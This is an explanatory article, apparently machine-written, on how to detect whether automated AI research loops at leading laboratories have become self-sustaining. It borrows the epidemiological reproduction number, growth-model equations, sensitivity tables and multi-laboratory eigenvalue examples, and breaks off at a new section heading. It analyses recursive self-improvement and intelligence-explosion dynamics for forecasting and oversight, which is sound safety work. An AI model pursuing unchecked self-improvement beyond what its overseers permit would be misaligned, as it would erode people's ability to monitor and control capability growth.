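# Detecting whether an automated AI research loop has become self-sustaining

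## What a self-improving research loop is, and what it means for it to sustain itself

A self-improving research loop is a research process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then contribute to the research themselves. The large AI companies now run such loops, which include people and computers as well as models. A loop is self-sustaining if its progress would keep speeding up without new staff, additional chips or any other outside help. Measuring whether a loop has reached that point is hard because the records are short and noisy.

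The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But the ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better it will be, or how long the one after it will take. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two things that could stop the explosion. Ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and research may lack something other than intelligence, such as computing power for experiments. Good's conclusion needed a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010 and called the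 "proportionality thesis", which is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Whether the thesis is true of a real laboratory is an empirical question.

### One turn of the loop

A turn of the loop begins with a model doing a researcher's work. It proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it and interprets the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own use of its Claude models, describes a trial from April 2026 in which agents (programs that let a model carry out long tasks on its own) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The trial measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model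 after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment.

The next step is testing, where that trial was less impressive. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which would do the next round of research. A discovery contributes to the loop only if it survives testing and reaches the next system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calls the share of discoveries that do so "operational closure", or closure for short, and separates it from autonomy. Closure can be high in a laboratory where people efficiently check and adopt the models' results, and it is low in a fully automated workflow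 whose results keep failing evaluation. Human review can also become a bottleneck, as it did at Anthropic when Claude wrote more of the company's code.

The results that survive go into the next model, for example as better training code or data, and that model then does research too. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, but the comparison between models is fair. It doesn't show how much of the improvement from one Claude to the next came from research by earlier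 Claudes and how much came from larger computers and more staff, which is what an observer of the loop most needs to know.

The generation time is the time between a gain and the further gains it makes possible. It can be short for a better programming tool, which colleagues can use the same week, and much longer for an idea that has to wait for the next big training run.

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code above 80 per cent in May, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The effect on the laboratories' rate of progress is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an outside estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace, but the range around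 that figure is wide.

### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Part of the confusion comes from people using "recursive self-improvement," the usual name for what goes on in such a loop, to mean at least three different things.

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. A note by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts Elon Musk among them. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also uses the term broadly, explaining it as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. It reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In this sense, the claim that AI is improving itself is almost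 certainly true but tells an observer very little. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition this wide could cover almost any technology in human history.

Others use the term to mean full automation. Anthropic reserves it for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code but people still choose the research problems, so feedback does not imply full automation.

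Self-sustaining acceleration is growth in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up while the number of researchers, the stock of chips and every other outside input stay constant. Full automation does not imply this either, though Good's argument treats them as the same thing. Suppose that AI systems do all of a laboratory's research, that doubling the efficiency of their algorithms doubles the amount of research they can do on the same computers, and that each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. Since the systems do research only twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes one and a half times as long, so successive doublings might take 12, 18 and 27 months. Progress slows even though the laboratory has no human researchers and its loop is fully closed. If each doubling took only one and a half times as much work as the last, the same fully automated laboratory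 would speed up, with doublings taking 12 months, then 9, then less than 7.

Full automation can slow research down at first. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones appear in Cunningham's survey of definitions, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a field of work going without people. A laboratory at that stage could dismiss its whole staff and continue, but much more slowly. Removing the people would raise output only at a later stage, which Cotra calls "supremacy".

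A research loop can also accelerate before it is fully automated. Burtsev's model keeps human researchers in the loop, and even if their number is fixed, the loop could in principle speed up by itself as better AI models make each of them steadily more productive. Jack Clark of Anthropic has distinguished a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which gains in the laboratories' productivity compound. The prosaic version is closer to what matters here, provided the compounding does not depend on growing budgets.

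Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. In the example with shrinking intervals, infinitely many doublings would fit inside four years if the pattern continued forever. It would not, because some algorithms are already near a natural ceiling, and the parts of the work that AI does not easily improve may hold back progress on the parts it does. A loop can therefore speed up by itself for a while and then stop doing so.

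### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists face a similar problem. They describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1, because each round of cases is larger than the last, and dies out when R is below 1, though it may make many people ill first.

A gain reproduces in a research loop by making research more productive, which leads to further improvements. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, until the added difficulty cancels the added productivity. R is the amount of further improvement found by that point, per unit of the original gain. Burtsev and Cunningham's group independently reached closely related versions of this threshold. Burtsev asked whether a small disturbance to a laboratory's progress grows or fades, while Cunningham's group multiplied together the strengths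 of the links in the loop.

If a loop with R at 0.5 receives one unit of gain from outside, such as a clever idea from a new employee, that unit leads to another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2. With R at 1.1, the sum is 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + …, which grows without limit. The table gives the running total, counting the original gain as the first generation.

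| R | After 3 generations | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.51 | 8.78 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 6.11 | 15.9 | 57.3 | no limit |

A loop with R below 1 is subcritical, one with R equal to 1 is critical, and one with R above 1 is supercritical. Only a supercritical loop can keep accelerating without people. A subcritical loop still helps, and it can help a lot. At R = 0.9, for example, each unit that people put in eventually becomes ten.

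The "no limit" entries assume that R stays constant, but R can change. Burtsev shows how R can rise above 1, speeding up the loop for a time, and then fall back below 1 as the remaining discoveries get harder, unless a new approach makes further discoveries easier. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the feedback currently below the threshold, though it appears to be strengthening. They stress how uncertain their inputs are.

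### Why a crossing is hard to see

A self-sustaining loop is hard to distinguish early on from one that will fizzle out. In the table, after three generations, a loop at 0.9 has turned one unit of gain into 2.71 and a loop at 1.1 has turned it into 3.31. Only the first will fizzle out, but the totals so far differ by about a fifth. The difference would be obvious after twenty generations, but no laboratory has a record of twenty comparable generations of models that did substantial research on their successors. Coding agents that run their own code, rather than suggesting lines for an engineer to paste, came into use at Anthropic only in 2025. In Burtsev's mathematics, too, self-driven growth just above the threshold is very slow at first, so a newly supercritical loop looks like ordinary progress.

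Measurements of progress are also rough. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll, 130 of its research staff gave a median estimate of four times as much output as they would have had without AI. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the real gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but according to Lorica, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

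The loop's outside inputs are growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. These inputs are like infected travellers arriving in a town during an epidemic. Arrivals alone can keep case counts climbing for months, even if the disease barely spreads among residents. For the same reason, Burtsev holds that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a supercritical loop.

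A steady outside input can also mislead observers while the loop is new. Suppose a laboratory's staff supply one unit of gain in every generation, and the loop switches on with R at 0.5. Progress per generation then goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, approaching 2. These are the running totals in the table's top row, because each generation now contains the offspring of all the earlier ones. An early observer would see the pace rise every generation and nearly double. That is about the size of the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic, but in this imaginary laboratory there is little further speed-up to come. With R at 1.1, progress per generation would instead go 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64. Progress accelerates at first in both cases, but the acceleration runs out when R is 0.5.

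Any detection method can therefore go wrong in two ways, and each needs a figure. The false alarm rate is the chance that the method signals a crossing when none has happened, and its power is the chance that it signals a crossing when one has. A naive rule might raise the alarm whenever the latest model's gain over its predecessor is larger than the previous gain. If the gains vary at random around a steady average, this rule gives a false alarm about half the time. A stricter rule might require four gains in a row, each larger than the last. Four random numbers fall into rising order once in 24 tries, so the false alarm rate drops to about 4 per cent for a laboratory whose true pace is steady. But the loop at 0.5 that is still climbing towards its ceiling would also trigger this rule. And if the gains really are growing by a tenth each generation, but the noise in the scores is much larger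 than a tenth, the stricter rule will need five models and still detect the crossing hardly more often than 4 per cent of the time.

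## The threshold in formulas: when each gain more than replaces itself

So far R has been an illustrative number. Calculating it for a real laboratory requires a model of how research effort turns into progress. Several recent studies of AI research start from the model proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995).

Jones wrote about whole economies. When Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever a given level of capability takes half as much computing power to train. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The model is:

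dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate of new improvements, L is research effort, and δ is a constant representing the researchers' productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its rate of improvement. The exponent β accounts for rising difficulty. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × L^λ × A^(−β), so if β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve.

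With a constant staff, growth therefore keeps slowing. It holds steady only if effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on things outside research, such as population growth. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

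Now suppose that machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains a common simplification, which is that algorithms twice as efficient let the same chips do twice as much research. Effort is then L = cA, where c depends on the number of chips, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A now rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research are above 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the same condition without algebra: progress accelerates if doubling the total research input more than doubles the output.

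The two imaginary laboratories from the previous section fit this equation. When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. In the laboratory where the work tripled each time, β was 1.58 and the returns to research were 0.63, so the doublings slowed. In the one where the work grew by half each time, β was 0.58 and the returns were 1.7, so the doublings sped up.

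### Total elasticity

Real laboratories use people as well as machines, and nobody knows the right formula for how the two combine. Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing one by using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. The relevant elasticity here is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when existing efficiency rises by one per cent and staff, chips and every other outside input stay constant.

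Efficiency affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, which β describes, and it makes the models more capable, so they do more research. The strength of the second effect is the product of its two links, from efficiency to capability and from capability to new improvements. The two effects add up to the total elasticity, and acceleration is self-sustaining if that total is above 1. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is new improvements divided by existing efficiency, so it rises only if new improvements grow by a larger percentage than efficiency does.

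While the total elasticity stays at exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, so efficiency grows exponentially without any new staff or chips. Above 1, growth is faster than exponential. Efficiency still grows when the elasticity is below 1. At 0.5, for example, it grows roughly as the square of time, so it keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Gain, closure and hardening

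Burtsev builds his model from quantities closer to what happens in a laboratory, and he adds a delay. His measure of capability, x, is based on the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard at fixed prices. Each time the cost halves, x rises by the same amount, so x is close to ln A, the natural logarithm of efficiency.

In his model the rate of progress is a baseline rate multiplied by two factors. One falls as x rises, because further progress gets harder. Burtsev's hardening, σ, is the proportional rate of that fall per unit of x. The other factor is feedback. If every AI discovery were put to use, one extra unit of x would raise research productivity at a proportional rate a, the gain. Closure, χ, reduces this to a realized gain of χa. It arrives after a delay τ. The reproduction number is:

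R = χa/σ

Suppose the gain is 2, hardening is 1 and closure is 0.4, so R is 0.8. If the laboratory improves its testing until closure reaches 0.6, R rises to 1.2 and the loop crosses the threshold, even though the model is no smarter.

Burtsev's threshold is the same as that of Cunningham and colleagues. Take x = ln A and set the delay to zero. Then dA/dt is A multiplied by dx/dt. A one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by one per cent through the first factor. Through the second, it raises dA/dt by χa per cent because of feedback and lowers it by σ per cent because of hardening. Adding these up gives:

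Total elasticity = 1 + χa − σ

This is above 1 exactly when χa is larger than σ, which is when R is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their condition into a product of three factors, which has to exceed 1:

- the returns to research;
- the elasticity of research effort to capability;
- the elasticity of capability to efficiency.

The returns to research are the elasticity of new improvements to effort, divided by σ, which is 1 minus the direct effect of existing efficiency on new improvements. Multiplying the numerator by the other two factors gives the realized gain, χa, so the product of all three factors is R. This version has no separate term for closure. A laboratory whose AI discoveries keep failing their tests would have a weak link from capability to new improvements. A METR (2026) note by two of the paper's authors calls this link the most uncertain relationship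 in the model. In the fully automated Jones model, the last two factors multiply to 1, so R is λ/β.

The agreement depends on measuring capability on a logarithmic scale. Ord uses chess to show why the scale matters. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. An observer who put raw efficiency into Burtsev's formulas instead of its logarithm would call any exponential growth supercritical. Whether scores on a benchmark index "accelerate" can likewise depend on the scale its makers chose.

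### Births and deaths

The small disturbance in Burtsev's model is a push that puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. Call the lead ξ. If v is the laboratory's pace, the lead changes according to:

dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(now) + vχa × ξ(a time τ ago)

This can be read as an equation for a population of units of lead. Each unit disappears at a rate of vσ per year, because a laboratory that is ahead faces harder problems and its expected path catches up, so a unit lasts 1/(vσ) years on average. While it lasts, it produces new units at a rate of vχa per year, which arrive after the delay. Multiplying this birth rate by the average lifetime gives R = χa/σ, the average number of new units that each unit produces.

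In this model, more money, chips or staff speed up births and deaths equally, so the pace v cancels out and R doesn't change. Burtsev notes, however, that extra computing power could also raise the gain or the closure.

The equation for ξ also describes the average size of a branching process, in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. Epidemiologists and reactor physicists have long estimated reproduction numbers in such processes, and the shared equation justifies borrowing their methods.

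But the individuals in this population are units of lead, and an improvement provides a lead only until the laboratory's staff would have found it themselves. Say an AI agent finds a faster training method in March that the staff would have found in September anyway. The method stays in use after September, but the only lead that remains, and so the only part that counts as offspring, is whatever the laboratory achieved by having the method six months early.

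Counting raw improvements can give a badly wrong estimate of R. In a laboratory with a steady pace, each generation contains about as many improvements as the last. If an observer credits every improvement to one parent in the previous generation, the average number of offspring comes out at about 1, whatever the true R. To estimate R, the observer needs to know which improvements would have happened without the parent.

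### How much a subcritical loop adds

A subcritical loop can still raise the pace of a laboratory whose outside inputs are growing. Suppose that growth in staff and chips for experiments would on its own make efficiency grow at a rate G₀. With feedback, efficiency grows at a faster rate, G, and this makes the AI researchers more productive. The extra research effort adds R × G to the growth rate. So G = G₀ + R × G, which gives:

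G = G₀/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5 the laboratory improves its algorithms twice as fast as it would without feedback, as long as R stays the same and its outside inputs keep growing at the old rate. At R = 0.8 it improves them five times as fast. If the outside inputs stop growing, G₀ is zero and the growth rate gradually falls towards zero, because it settles at a multiple of G₀.

The multiplier rises steeply near the threshold, and growth behaves similarly in a model of the whole economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8 per cent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, while automating 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth. They assume that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck, so these percentages are probably too low.

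The formula for G also assumes that the computing power used to train each model stays constant. In practice it is growing, and larger training runs produce more capable models, which then do more research. If training compute grows at a rate T, and capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, the formula becomes G = (G₀ + R × T)/(1 − R). If R = 0.5 and T = G₀, efficiency grows three times as fast as it would without AI researchers. An observer who overlooked the growth in training compute would attribute the tripling to the multiplier alone and infer that R was 0.67.

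### Delay

The delay τ has no effect on whether R is above 1. It affects how soon anyone could notice. In Burtsev's model, once R is above 1 a small lead eventually grows exponentially, at a rate s that solves:

s + vσ = vχa × e^(−sτ)

Close to the threshold, the solution is approximately s = vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ). Suppose the product of hardening and pace, vσ, is 1 per year, so that without feedback a lead would shrink by nearly two-thirds in a year. Let the delay be half a year, which Burtsev uses as a plausible research cycle, and let R be 1.1. Then s is about 0.065 per year, and the lead takes about 11 years to double. In two years it grows by only 14 per cent, which the noise in any current benchmark could hide.

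A laboratory can shorten the wait by doing research faster, but the lead cannot grow faster than ln R divided by τ, because each round of gains has to wait for the next system. At that limit, with R = 1.1, the lead is multiplied by 1.1 every half-year cycle and takes a little over seven cycles to double. The table gives the time a lead takes to double at different values of R.

| R | No delay, vσ = 1 per year | Half-year delay, vσ = 1 per year | Half-year delay, unlimited pace |
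|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.9 years | 10.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 2.0 | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |

A loop with R = 2 would be obvious within a few years, but one with R = 1.1 might go unnoticed for longer than the large laboratories have existed, unless R kept rising. It may well do so as the models get better.

### Acceleration without a vertical asymptote

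In the fully automated Jones equation, any exponent on A above 1, even 1.01, makes efficiency go to infinity at a definite date. This result doesn't show that every supercritical loop will do the same.

Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. A real loop runs in steps that take time. If every step takes at least, say, a week, only a finite number of steps fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount of capability, so the total on that date is finite, however large the gains are.

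A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so an asymptote is possible. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. The only other condition is that capability grows without bound as the number of steps increases. The gain per step doesn't have to increase, and can even shrink if it doesn't shrink too fast.

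Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and better pretraining takes months. In a strong loop, he thinks growth would probably speed up while machines replace people and the generation time falls. It would then settle into a faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, and level off as capability approaches some ceiling.

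He also concludes that measurements over a limited range can't settle whether growth ends in an asymptote without strong assumptions about the rest, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of capability. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it is limited. Present data could in principle answer the more modest question of whether R is above 1 now.

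### How supercritical spells end

In Burtsev's main scenarios, hardening increases as the current way of building AI approaches its limit. He measures capability, x, on a scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit, and sets hardening equal to 2/(1 − x). Hardening starts at 2, reaches 4 halfway, and goes to infinity at the limit, so R must eventually fall to zero. Closure rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the models improve, so R climbs at first and then declines.

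Burtsev ran this model with four strengths of feedback. He set the timescale so that, without feedback, capability would reach the halfway mark in 24 years, in line with surveys in which experts put human-level AI around 2050. The other numbers are illustrative. The highest R in each row follows from his formulas.

| Scenario | Gain a | Highest R | Years to reach 0.5 | Years to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
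| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the weakly supercritical scenario, R is above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, and it never exceeds 1.06. An observer would find this very hard to detect. Yet capability reaches the halfway mark in about half the time it would take without feedback. Most of that speedup must come from feedback that was strong throughout, rather than from the brief period when R was above 1. Growth changes character at the threshold, but a loop whose R peaked at 0.95 would probably have much the same consequences as one whose R peaked at 1.06.

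A spell can also end without hardening, if AI improves one part of the training process and leaves another untouched. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing requirements add together. If each uses half the computing, a one per cent improvement in the first raises overall efficiency by half a per cent. Once AI has made the first process nine times as efficient, that process uses only a tenth of the remaining computing, and a further one per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by a tenth of a per cent. The feedback through that process is then a fifth as strong as it was. However much AI improves the first process, overall efficiency can never more than double.

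Efficiency could also accelerate without capability doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would not help until the laboratory had enough computing power to exploit them, so capability would stall if the stock of chips were fixed.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to how the Jones equation treats effort. If λ is constant, adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible, since no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work.

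He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully go on at once, which better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition for an explosion holds. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently raise the growth rate without endless acceleration.

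Trammell's objection weakens any estimate of R based on historical data. Such data can show that adding researchers helped in the past, but human research teams were never nearly as large as the automated workforce would be. A laboratory whose algorithms improved faster than its research inputs grew might therefore still fail to take off. But if algorithms have improved more slowly than inputs have grown, an explosion on fixed inputs is impossible in Trammell's model too.

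### Several loops at once

The value of R also depends on what counts as part of the loop. So far, chip purchases have counted as an outside input. But better AI earns money, which buys more chips, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their condition, along with a similar one for data. The strengths of the routes add up, so a software loop at 0.7 and an investment loop at 0.4 would together exceed 1. Such a system could accelerate while the laboratory kept buying chips, but would slow down if it stopped buying them.

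Chip research is another route to the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a vertical asymptote within six years. The equations are continuous, so Ord's point about generation times applies to that date. The result is also little evidence about software research alone, because the feedback runs through hardware and the wider economy.

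Laboratories also affect one another by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff and using each other's models. Burtsev describes this with a table called a reproduction matrix, in which each entry is the amount of further lead that one unit of lead in one laboratory produces in the same laboratory or in another. The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the total lead eventually grows each generation.

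Take two identical laboratories. One unit of lead in either produces 0.7 units at home and 0.4 in the other, so the matrix is:

| | From laboratory 1 | From laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To laboratory 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To laboratory 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The largest eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. If laboratory 1 gains one unit, the next generation has 0.7 units there and 0.4 in laboratory 2. The generation after that has 0.65 and 0.56. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1.21, growing by 10% each generation, although either laboratory alone would be well below the threshold.

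Benefits must flow in both directions to raise the largest eigenvalue above 0.7. If laboratory 2 learned from laboratory 1 but gave nothing back, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.7, however much laboratory 2 learned. An auditor with full access to laboratory 1 who counted only the gains that stayed there would also calculate 0.7, and would declare the loop subcritical even when the network as a whole was not.

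Burtsev compares three such networks in simulations. In the first, three closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. In the second, three laboratories share a great deal, and each is subcritical on its own. They put in a fifth less effort than the closed laboratories but go from 0.5 to 0.8 on his capability scale in 2.8 years, while the closed laboratories take 6.1. In the third, rival blocs put in a fifth more effort than the closed laboratories and exchange improvements unevenly, with a network R of about 1.15. They reach 0.5 first, after 9 years, but then take about 4.5 more years to reach 0.8.

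## Estimating the reproduction number from its parts

The most direct way to estimate R is to multiply measurements of its three factors: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. An observer can do this without waiting for several more generations of models. But errors in the factors compound, and nobody has a good measurement of how research effort responds to AI capability.

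### What each factor needs

As long as efficiency grows at a steady rate, the returns to research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Training records give the growth rate of efficiency, since they show how much less computing power a new model needed to match an older one. The growth rate of effort is harder to measure because effort combines staff, computing power for experiments, and inference compute, which is the computing power used to run finished models, including those that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these ingredients, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reason that a laboratory that spends its money well gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each ingredient, so its spending shares show how much each one contributes.

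The laboratories don't publish those shares. But in the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency, staff and chips each roughly triple every year. If all the ingredients triple, the weights don't matter, and the returns are ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

They estimate how capability responds to efficiency using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They assume that halving the computing power an algorithm needs is worth the same as doubling the number of chips, so they can use the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute. That slope is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They consider this the best measured of the factors. That may change, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*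 that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The remaining factor is the percentage by which research effort rises when the models gain one ECI point. Studies of AI's effect on productivity rarely report this, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be for R to reach 1. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

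For comparison, they use the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives an R of roughly 0.6, or 0.56 without rounding.

In a laboratory with these numbers, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which makes research about 1.5 times as productive. With returns of 1, this eventually multiplies efficiency by about 1.5. That is a little over half a doubling, so the second gain is smaller than the first.

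### How far the estimate moves

The table varies one input at a time across the estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, keeping the others at the values above. In the staff row, staff account for a third of research spending, as one estimate of training costs suggests, and the rest goes on chips, which grow 3.3-fold a year.

| Input | Range | R |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.5-fold to 10-fold | 0.21 to 1.18 |
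| Yearly growth of staff | 2-fold to 3-fold | 0.60 to 0.53 |
| Speed-up of researchers over 16 ECI points | 1.4-fold to 4-fold | 0.14 to 0.56 |
| All three together | least to most favourable | 0.05 to 1.26 |

The growth of efficiency matters most, and the highest estimate of it is enough on its own to put R above the threshold. But the lowest estimate covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in small models, while the highest covers everything that makes models better for a given amount of computing. For a loop running on a fixed stock of chips, the actual growth rate could be nearer the lowest estimate, because some algorithmic gains appear only when training runs get larger.

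Cunningham and colleagues estimate the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5 but give no range. It would have to be 11.5 for R to reach 1. The estimate of 6.5 may be too high, because newer models usually have both more computing power and better algorithms. If a regression doesn't fully separate the two, its estimate of the effect of computing power includes some of the effect of better algorithms.

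The fourfold figure describes people's output, but research also needs computing power for experiments. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, and R falls to 0.19.

On the other hand, the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, whereas R today depends on what the latest point added. Suppose researchers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The total increase is still fourfold, but the recent response is 17 per cent per point and R is 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably been rising, so their calculation doesn't rule out that R is already above 1.

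The same factor can also be estimated from spending instead of surveys. If better AI researchers can substitute for more of them, the response equals the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by an exponent, γ, which measures how many extra copies one ECI point is worth. Published work implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. With a tenth of spending on inference, R would be only 0.1 to 0.2. If γ is 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on inference to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. These values of γ come from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks, so they may be badly out of date.

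The calibration also dates from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. On that guess, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by 1.67. Adding the growth of training compute to both sides of the earlier formula for G shows that steady feedback multiplies the pace of capability growth by 1/(1 − R). A multiplier of 1.67 corresponds to R = 0.4, and METR's wider range for the pace, 1.3 to 3 times the old one, gives about 0.2 to 0.5. This is weak evidence that the loop is subcritical, because the formula can only produce values below 1 and underestimates R while the pace is still climbing.

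### Asking researchers how much faster they are

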